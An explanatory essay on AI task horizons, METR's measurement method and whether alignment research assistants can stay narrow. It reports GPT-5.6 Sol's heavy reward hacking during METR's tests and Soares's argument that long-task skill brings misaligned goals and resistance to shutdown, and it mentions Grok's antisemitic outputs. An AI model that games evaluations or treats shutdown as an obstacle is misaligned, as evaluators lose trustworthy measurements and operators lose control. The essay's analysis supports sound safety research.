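# Longer AI task horizons and whether research assistants can stay narrow

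## What it means for a research assistant to be narrow

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some alignment plans give much of this research to AI itself. A system of roughly human ability would suggest experiments, write the code for them and read the results, while human researchers direct and check the work. These plans are easier to defend if the system stays a narrow assistant, meaning that its directors limit its task, means, duration and reach, however broad its knowledge. In 2023 the best systems could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, and by 2026 they could finish tasks that take many hours. Research tasks that long may require lasting goals, planning, recovery from errors and self-monitoring. People disagree about whether those abilities together amount to general strategic agency, which is the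 capacity to choose and revise one's own subgoals across domains over long periods, taking account of how other people and systems will respond.

### The proposal of 2022

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, is an early and explicit version of the plan. They knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. So they chose the smaller goal of building a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can, and having it help align its successors. People would gradually move from producing research to reviewing it. They wrote that "we only need 'narrower' AI systems" with human-level ability in the relevant domains for this.

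Leike, Schulman and Wu expected such systems to be easier to align than general-purpose ones, or ones much smarter than people, partly because people could still judge their work. OpenAI's main method was to train models on human judgements of their output, which works only while those judgements are correct. The three thought alignment research was substantially easier to evaluate than to produce. A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". It argued that people will not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so methods that depend on human supervision will not carry over to superintelligence. Leike, now at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that people will be able to read and understand what a human-level researcher does, because the work lies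 in their own field.

The rest of the reasoning concerns language models themselves. They start with a great deal of knowledge from internet text, including knowledge of human values. They can do much of the research in words and code, without unrestricted internet access. "Out of the box", according to the 2022 statement, they "aren't independent agents" and so do not pursue goals of their own in the world.

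The words "out of the box" describe a model that produces text when prompted and then stops. Developers have since built agents from such models. An agent here is a language model that acts in a loop: it uses tools, sees the results and chooses its next step. The software around the model, its scaffold, runs the loop, keeps notes and memory, and connects the tools. Developers also rely far more on reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Leike recalled in 2026 that nobody could be sure in advance that models could be aligned through this change, because in some accounts of how AI goes wrong, models become agentic and learn to pursue harmful intermediate goals. He judged that developers had so far managed the problems that did appear. Still, a claim about unmodified language models is not enough to establish whether a research agent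 of 2026 is narrow.

Leike, Schulman and Wu raised the main objection themselves. They wrote that models that can speed up alignment research might be no easier to align than fully general AI, and that the least capable useful ones "might already be too dangerous" without proper alignment. Filan (2023), in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, put a similar worry to Leike. A useful researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal, take unobvious steps and think well about misalignment, and that combination might itself be dangerous. Leike called this an empirical question about which skills appear first. Developers can measure how good a model is at deception, or at copying itself out of their computers, and compare that with its research ability.

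Leike was firmer about long-run goals, which he said were "not needed at all". Small, well-scoped tasks would be enough, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiments. The model would have to optimise only over the next few thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), and a general recipe would then combine the pieces. Filan replied that even choosing the next experiment requires somebody to have the larger aim in mind. Leike agreed, and said people would supply that aim as context in the prompt. They would reward a suggestion because it looked good to them at the time, without waiting years to learn how the project turned out.

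Parts of the proposal are now ordinary practice. By Leike's account, during 2025 Anthropic's model Claude came to write almost all of the research code, run standard workflows mostly by itself and do most of the transcript reading. In 2026, researchers reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that they had given agents a complete but bounded project, which was to develop further training that makes a model less prone to failures such as deception and flattery. The best resulting method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, according to the post. The researchers could score the results on safety benchmarks, but much research has no such convenient measure.

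### Five kinds of limit

In the 2022 statement, "narrower" refers to ability in particular subject areas. But the same passage describes the wide knowledge of language models as an advantage, and Leike told Filan that a system knowing a lot of facts "isn't particularly scary". If narrowness makes these assistants safer, most of the safety must come from limits on something other than subject matter. An assistant can be narrow in at least five ways.

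*Subject knowledge* is the range of fields in which the system performs well. A program that only predicts protein shapes is narrow in this respect, but no large language model is.

The standard measure of task length is the task horizon, or time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is estimated to complete at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long the AI itself runs, which is usually much shorter. A horizon of some number of hours also does not mean that people can safely hand over every shorter task. In a 2026 note for METR, a lead researcher on the original horizon paper pointed out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Horizons keep growing, and Kinniment, Shetty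 and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

METR's rule about what counts as one task also bears on narrowness. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A long horizon in this sense therefore implies some ability to use earlier work in later choices, though the agent may carry forward only a record of its attempts.

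A system's *freedom in choosing means* depends on whether people prescribe the steps or only the result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade this freedom on a scale from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. About halfway up the scale, the system does most of the work independently but still needs a person's input for critical decisions.

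*Persistence of goals between sessions* can involve two kinds of goal. An assigned goal is one that an agent takes from its instructions and drops when the task ends. If the task takes a month, the scaffold may store the goal in a file and reload it every morning, and the person in charge can edit or delete the file. A standing goal is one that an agent pursues across different tasks and contexts, whatever it was asked to do. It need not be stored in any file, and a new instruction does not remove it. Plans for narrow assistants can allow assigned goals to persist between sessions, but they have to exclude standing goals.

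*Reach of action* is what the system can change in the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The 2022 proposal limited reach by doing without unrestricted internet access.

A system can lose one of these limits and keep the others. A chat model that spends ten minutes checking the statistics in a draft paper may have read more medicine and law than any living person, but it makes few decisions, affects nothing outside the conversation and keeps no goal afterwards. An assistant that checks for crashed experiments every morning keeps one assigned goal for months, though each session takes minutes. An agent in a sealed test computer might be completely free to choose its methods but able to affect almost nothing outside that computer.

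Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four existing systems on scales from 0 to 5. They use "efficacy" to mean a system's causal impact on an environment, and "goal complexity" to mean how far it can break an aim into subgoals and manage them together.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
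| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy but differ on every other scale. The car has more autonomy and more impact than either, but within a single line of work. Although these ratings are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's judgements rather than measurements, and the systems are now old, they make it hard to treat agency as a single quantity. The scales also don't separate length of task from persistence of goals, because both fall under goal complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note, though, that a model that remembers only single episodes is severely limited in pursuing long-term goals, and that adding memory, tools or reasoning can change the profile of the same underlying model. Whether an assistant is narrow therefore depends on its scaffold and permissions as well as on the model.

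By definition, a growing task horizon loosens only the limit on task length. The question for the 2022 proposal is whether developers can keep the other limits as that one loosens, especially the limits on how freely the assistant chooses its means and on persistent goals.

### Why the definition of agency matters

Researchers have not agreed on what agency is. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes a "lack of consensus in the field" and adopts working definitions for its own experiments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions, some of which differ on whether an agent's goals are its own or come from its design. Franklin and Graesser (1997) say an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) says agents act "in order to meet their design objectives". Shavit and colleagues (2023) proposed that agentic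 systems are those whose actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development distinguishes "AI agents" from "agentic AI" in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, its summary of a longer report. In its usage, an AI agent perceives and acts with a degree of autonomy to achieve specific goals, while agentic AI generally refers to several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

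The definition of "agentic" can settle whether long tasks require agency before anyone looks at evidence. Suppose a scientist assigns an agent a three-day research project, and the agent finishes it without anyone prescribing the steps. The agent is agentic under Shavit and colleagues' definition because it did this, which makes the answer trivial. It may not be agentic under Franklin and Graesser's, since the agenda was the scientist's. Two people could agree on everything that happened during the project and still reach opposite conclusions. Once they clarify their definitions, any remaining disagreement is about what the agent does when the task ends, when its instructions change, or when the quickest way past an obstacle is one that nobody authorised.

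Strategic agency is also different from having standing goals. A lawyer who runs a client's case for five years chooses subgoals, abandons some of them and anticipates the other side, but does all this to achieve the client's aim and moves on when the case closes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale makes a similar distinction between levels 4 and 5. At level 4, where they place Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a system divides a complex goal into many subgoals and balances them. It generates its own goal structures, without bound, only at level 5. Evidence that long research needs something like level 4 would not show that it needs level 5, or that training for level 4 tends to produce level 5.

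### The abilities in dispute

Four abilities come up in nearly every version of the argument: keeping a goal, planning, recovering from errors and monitoring oneself. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training method fails on large models. The agent has to keep to that question over hundreds of steps and put the experiments in a sensible order. When a bug spoils a run, it has to discard the result and fix the code. It also has to notice if it has drifted into improving a score that no longer bears on the question. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes the growth of horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, together with better reasoning and tool use, so longer horizons seem to partly reflect at least one of these abilities, error recovery. All four would be just as useful to a system pursuing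 an aim that nobody had given it, which is why their growth worries some researchers.

There are three main views of what longer task horizons mean. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the ability to overcome repeated obstacles on a long task is the same as the ability to pursue a goal. Others hold that an agent can plan and persist through a task of any length without a goal of its own, because it can take its aim from the user's instructions and drop it afterwards. A third group reads longer horizons mainly as a sign of fewer errors at each step, and sees no reason why making fewer errors should make a system more of an agent.

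## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

All three views start from the same series of measurements, nearly all of which come from METR. Even Epoch AI, a research institute with its own *METR Time Horizons* page, takes the figures directly from METR's analysis. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the problem METR set out to solve. Models soon earn nearly full marks on a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, and the new scores are not comparable with the old. METR's solution was to rate every task, easy or hard, by how long a skilled person takes to do it.

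### How METR calculates a horizon

METR draws its tasks from three collections. In the version it introduced in January 2026, 66 tasks are single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 157 are fuller problems, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The remaining five are research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress given eight hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus describes a task near the top of the range that requires a programmer to match incoming payments and avoid duplicates across time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and in METR's data human experts take 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

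To measure how long a task takes, METR contracts professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience and asks them to work as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4). Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took to complete the task while checking it for faults.

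METR then puts the model into a scaffold, adjusts the set-up on a small separate group of tasks, and runs the resulting agent on the main suite. The agent makes about six to eight independent attempts at each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it may use. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers check suspicious passes for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

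The last step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale every doubling takes up the same space, so going from one minute to two counts for as much as going from five hours to ten. The equation in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

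where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For each model, METR looks for the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that one family cannot dominate the result. To estimate the uncertainty, it redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and fits the curve again each time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

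### A worked example

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve relating task length to success rate.

The odds of success are four to one for a 27-minute task and even for a 289-minute task. The odds therefore fall by a factor of four over about 3.4 doublings of task length, so each doubling cuts them by a third (a slope of about 0.41 per doubling, with β about 0.58). The curve gives a success rate of about 43% for an eight-hour task, which is 0.73 doublings beyond the 50% point, and 22% for a 40-hour task, which is about three doublings beyond it.

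The last two percentages only illustrate the shape of the curve. The original suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the revised suite has none over 30 hours, so the 40-hour figure lies beyond the measured range. The shape still helps explain what a horizon is, because it shows success falling gradually as tasks get longer, with no abrupt drop at 289 minutes. The agent already fails one in five tasks at about half an hour, and if the curve held, it would still finish some tasks that take a person a week. The same curve would put the 98% horizon at about 22 seconds. METR does not publish horizons at such high success rates because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

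An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may also pass some of them every time and fail others every time. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent passed about a third of the tasks every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. So human time predicts the average success rate well enough, but whether a given agent can do a particular task often depends on something else about the task.

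### The series since 2023

The table shows selected models, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. "TH1" is the original suite and "TH1.1" is the revised one.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon, TH1 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 5.4 min (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 56 min (28–94) | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | 2025 | 94 min (48–165) | 121 min (74–201) |
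| GPT-5 | 2025 | 138 min (68–281) | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 289 min (110–1,268) | 320 min (170–729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | – | 11 h 59 min (5–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 2026 | – | at least 16 h |

The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or were easy to reward-hack. METR also switched to different testing software, which mattered less than the new tasks. But two of the five models METR compared, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better.

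The first five figures in the right-hand column date from January 2026, and those for the more recent models are probably somewhat too high. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, this overstated the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time. The correction reduced recent horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older models. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

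The intervals also become very wide with Opus 4.6. A suite can measure a model's time horizon only if it contains some tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that its estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier. Because the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, he could not tell whether the jump was real or a statistical artefact. David Rein of METR wrote at the time that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

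### How fast horizons double

METR's January figures for the doubling time depend heavily on where the trend line starts.

| Trend starts in | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (using TH1 values for the oldest models) |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, 131 days by about 7, and 89 days by about 17. As a rough check, we can compare the first and last models in the table above with definite values. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months, which is close to METR's figure for the period since 2023.

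Part of the apparent speed-up since 2023 came from changing the tasks. On the revised suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for the earlier models and a higher one for the later model made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Still, both suites show faster growth after 2024 than over the whole period. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* put the new pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of what developers spend on computing.

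Doubling times are more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double, but the growth rate would stay the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the growth rate. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler says the published data cannot rule out.

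### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next round of evaluations, which tested publicly available models, mainly on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original. Growth remained exponential, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding.

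The numbers in circulation are second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology publication The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January figures for the trends since 2023 and since 2024. If the number is right, growth continued at about its recent pace through 2026.

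Before the update, people had estimated the horizons of the newest models indirectly. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Among the models METR had measured, a five-point increase on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This roughly agrees with the reported working week but only weakly confirms it, because converting index points into hours relies on METR's earlier horizons. Based on data from OpenAI and Google about their own research, Naam thinks all such figures greatly overstate what AI does in practice.

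### Why the long end is uncertain

The evidence is thinnest for long tasks, which matter most to this question. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them and estimated the rest. Using tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, METR calculated that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task labelled as 16 hours might take four.

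These errors probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the largest values in any noisy set of numbers tend to be too high, so the tasks with the longest labels are probably shorter than labelled. METR estimated very tentatively that removing the noise would lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. In a simpler test, counting every task labelled as longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%, so a few greatly overestimated tasks do not alone explain the long horizons.

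Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can still change the result substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the research-engineering problems, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only reflects how strongly a few tasks can affect the estimate.

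The choice of curve can also give a better model a shorter 50% horizon. METR took the results for Opus 4.6 and replaced every failure on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. This hypothetical model does at least as well as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon came out at 9 hours instead of 12. Occasional failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including one that treats failure as an event that can happen at any point in a task. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% point and about 2 at the 80% point.

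Choosing a different curve would not fix a more basic problem, which is that longer tasks are not always harder for models. Commenters in the LessWrong thread *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* noticed that Claude models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, whereas METR's logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer. One commenter suspected that heavy reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had weakened the link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for the model.

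Measured task length also depends on who is timed. METR compares the people it hires to new employees or freelancers, because they come to each task without background knowledge. A professional who already knows the project would often be much faster, by a factor of up to ten according to an estimate that Naam reports, so a "12-hour" task might take them little more than an hour. METR also averages only the successful attempts, which causes an error in the opposite direction, because someone giving up after six hours is also evidence that the task is long. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%.

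### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Because METR scores its tasks automatically, an agent can pass some of them without doing the work. METR's review for reward hacking normally catches such cases and changes a few scores. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced so many of these cases that its result depended on how METR treated them.

METR tested Sol before its release. R&D World reports that METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it acts or answers. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated. METR (2026) calculated three different horizons from the same set of attempts.

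| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its standard rule | about 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Discarded them | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 h | far outside the reliable range |

The lowest value would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the gap to stepping on a scale in boots and seeing your weight go from 130 pounds to over 3,000, which would make you doubt the scale.

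Each rule has a different fault. An agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the agent with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which raised the upper end of the interval to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement. It judged Sol's capability from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend.

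This matters for a plan that depends on narrow assistants, because a person who hands over a week of research wants to know whether the agent can finish it by permitted means. Only the first of METR's rules is meant to measure that, and it counts an agent that cheated the same as one that could not do the task.

### Objections to the tasks and to human time

Nathan Witkin makes the harshest published criticism in *Against the METR graph*. He argues that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace much of the professional workforce or endanger humanity, though people often take it as a sign that one or the other will happen. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of people, drawn from its researchers' own peers. He adds that the 80% horizons grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizons people usually quote, but are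 much shorter.

METR concedes most of the point about realism, as Witkin acknowledges. Its original paper lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and do substantially worse when their work is graded as a whole instead of by an automatic test. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

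The criticism of the sample is harder to settle. METR describes the people it hires as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That answers any suggestion that they were incompetent, but not the concern that they were too few or unrepresentative. Together with ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the criticism casts the most doubt on particular values, such as 12 hours for Opus 4.6. It casts much less doubt on the finding that horizons on this kind of task have grown exponentially, because people who were too slow by the same factor on every task would not change the growth rate.

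Marcus praises METR's tasks as diverse and often challenging, and he calls most of the technical report responsibly written, but he faults METR's blog and social media posts for dropping the report's qualifications. His main objection is that the measure's premise is flawed. It grades a problem's difficulty by how long a human expert takes, then grades an AI system by the human time of the problems it gets right half the time. He also ridicules a prediction that circulated with the graph, that within a year AI would do a reasonable job on most messy intellectual tasks of over an hour. He recalls that models had trouble finding the letter "r" in "strawberry", which takes a person a second or two.

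METR's own results support Marcus's objection. GPT-5 passes a third of the two-hour tasks every time and fails another third every time, and Claude models do better on some long tasks than on shorter ones. Neither would happen if human time captured how difficult a task is for AI. Human time is still a useful measure of progress, since stronger models keep passing tasks that take people longer. But it is a poor guide to whether an agent can do a particular piece of research, which is what someone deciding what to delegate needs to know.

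### Difficulty in human time is not persistence

Agents usually run for much less time than people need for the same task, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon need not hold on to a purpose for 12 hours. Agents are faster mainly because they take fewer steps. They look fewer things up, and they often write a program in one go that a person would build through many rounds of testing. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in 2.4 hours.

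A pass also counts the same however the agent achieved it. One agent might write the whole solution from memory, while another makes a hundred attempts, noticing and working around each fault. Both raise the horizon equally, but only the second has shown much persistence or error recovery. To tell them apart, researchers have to read the record of what each agent did.

Every run starts with written instructions and stops at a limit on time and text, so the goal is assigned throughout. The score does not show whether the agent would drop that goal if the instructions changed, or would carry any of it into other work. None of the tasks in METR's original paper involved other agents, so those horizons do not measure how well an agent anticipates others, which strategic agency requires.

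## The view that finishing long tasks and pursuing goals are one ability

A score on METR's tasks does not show how an agent completed them. In a short November 2023 post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Nate Soares argues that the only practical way to complete long real-world tasks is to keep returning to the target whenever something gets in the way. He called the post vague and almost tautological.

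Some people noticed that language models did not seem to want anything, and asked when those who had predicted goal-directed AI would change their minds. Soares replied that the models of 2023 were also bad at long tasks, such as a novel large-scale engineering project or a series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He regards these two observations as more or less the same fact. On that view, the apparent lack of desires in early models was not evidence against him, because those models could not yet do the work that requires wanting things. The view also implies that models should want things more as they become able to complete longer tasks.

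### What Soares means by wanting

Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim that the system has feelings or that anything inside it resembles human desire. His example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of his institute. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, it would make sense to talk about its goals, whatever was going on inside it.

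Soares treats wanting as a matter of degree, and gives chess programs as an example of real systems that already have some. A strong program wins however its opponent moves. Soares considers this the same thing as reliably steering the board toward checkmating the opponent, as though the program had checkmate as a goal.

One commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a chess program does nothing to stop you from flipping the board over or swapping the pieces, because it has no model of the world in which the game is played. The commenter concluded that if chess programs count as wanting things, we can infer little about how a system behaves in the world from the fact that it wants things. If they don't, a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

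We can answer much of this by specifying which obstacles a system can overcome. A chess program can overcome only an opponent's legal moves. A research agent has to deal with crashed jobs, missing data and missing account permissions, which are much closer to the obstacles Soares has in mind. But the chess example shows that a system can pursue a target very persistently inside one small domain and not at all outside it.

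### The argument in steps

Soares's main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Long tasks in the real world meet obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed reliably at such tasks, a system has to find a way past each obstacle and then return to its original target.
3. A system that reliably returns to a target despite obstacles wants that target in the behaviourist sense.
4. So as systems get better at long tasks, they also come to want things more, in that sense.

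Soares had defended the first premise, which is a claim about the world, in more detail in an earlier comment, using the example of biology experiments. To write the whole plan in advance, the planner would need a branch for every possible result. If each experiment had just three possible results, a plan for 20 successive experiments would have about 3.5 billion branches. Surprising results also make a scientist rethink the concepts behind the experiment, and the planner would have to do that rethinking for every imagined result as well as the real ones. The only practical plan is to have a reasoner think through each result as it arrives. Similarly, nobody can list the right moves in a chess game before it begins.

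Soares supports the second premise by arguing that a system that wandered off towards something new at every obstacle would not reliably reach its original target. Another commenter gives a more exact version of this idea, which can be applied to METR's figures. If an agent completes 80% of a certain kind of task, obstacles that defeat it can arise in at most 20% of its attempts, and it must have some way past every other obstacle it meets. The premise is hard to deny in this form. The third premise is a definition, so the conclusion follows.

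Soares also appeals to evolution. People want good meals and the admiration of their friends, and they find new ways to get them when the old ways fail, such as after hunting a prey animal to extinction. He thinks evolution did not arrive at lasting wants by accident. In *The Road to Wanting*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare thermostats with *Sphex* wasps. The wasps can handle a wider range of problems, especially where their behaviour looks less like following a fixed recipe and more like learning from experience. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that further steps in the same direction explain why evolution keeps producing animals that behave as though they want things.

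Not all human wants last, though. A commenter compared many of her wants to an apple-pie business that opens when pies are profitable, closes when they aren't, and doesn't try to keep itself going. Someone replied that the business is only a means, and that its owner's wishes for money, status and a secure family do persist. Both descriptions seem right, and an assigned goal could resemble either the business or the owner's wishes. The evolutionary evidence shows that lasting wants are one good way of coping with obstacles, but not that every target a creature pursues flexibly becomes a lasting want.

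### Whose target the system pursues

Soares also claims, with "even less argument" by his own account, that the target a system must pursue to do well on long tasks need not be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. His example is again evolution. Early humans pursued food, warmth and friendship, which together led them to have many descendants. Aliens watching them might have concluded that humans were trying to spread their genes. Humans later invented birth control, which showed that spreading their genes had never been their aim. Soares expects an AI's real targets to be a similar "tangled web of correlates" of whatever its training rewarded.

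One commenter doubted that attentive aliens would have made this mistake. The Kahun Papyrus, an Egyptian medical text from about 1850 BCE, contains contraceptive recipes, and people had probably tried to avoid pregnancy ever since they understood its cause. If so, careful observers might notice a gap between what training rewards and the system's goals early on.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a more recent example in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from the supplement. xAI instructed its model Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as confirmation that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode is good evidence that developers can get behaviour very different from what they intended, but weaker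 evidence that Grok had a stable goal of its own.

Soares concludes from his two claims that a system with the wrong target that is very good at noticing and removing obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. The table lists the three claims separately.

| Claim | What supports it | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that are better at long tasks want things more | The three premises | Evidence that the AI itself returns to the target, without people steering it back |
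| The target may not be the intended one | The comparison with human evolution, and cases such as Grok | Evidence that current training methods miss in the same way |
| The system will resist being shut down | Both claims above | Evidence that skill with ordinary obstacles extends to the decisions of the people in charge |

High reliability alone cannot establish the third claim. If operators stop one run in every thousand, an agent that always stops when told to could still complete 99.9% of its tasks. Soares's case therefore depends on the skill being general. He expects training to produce a "generalized obstacle-surmounting engine" because nobody can list the obstacles beforehand. He sees no reason why such a system would make an exception for its operators.

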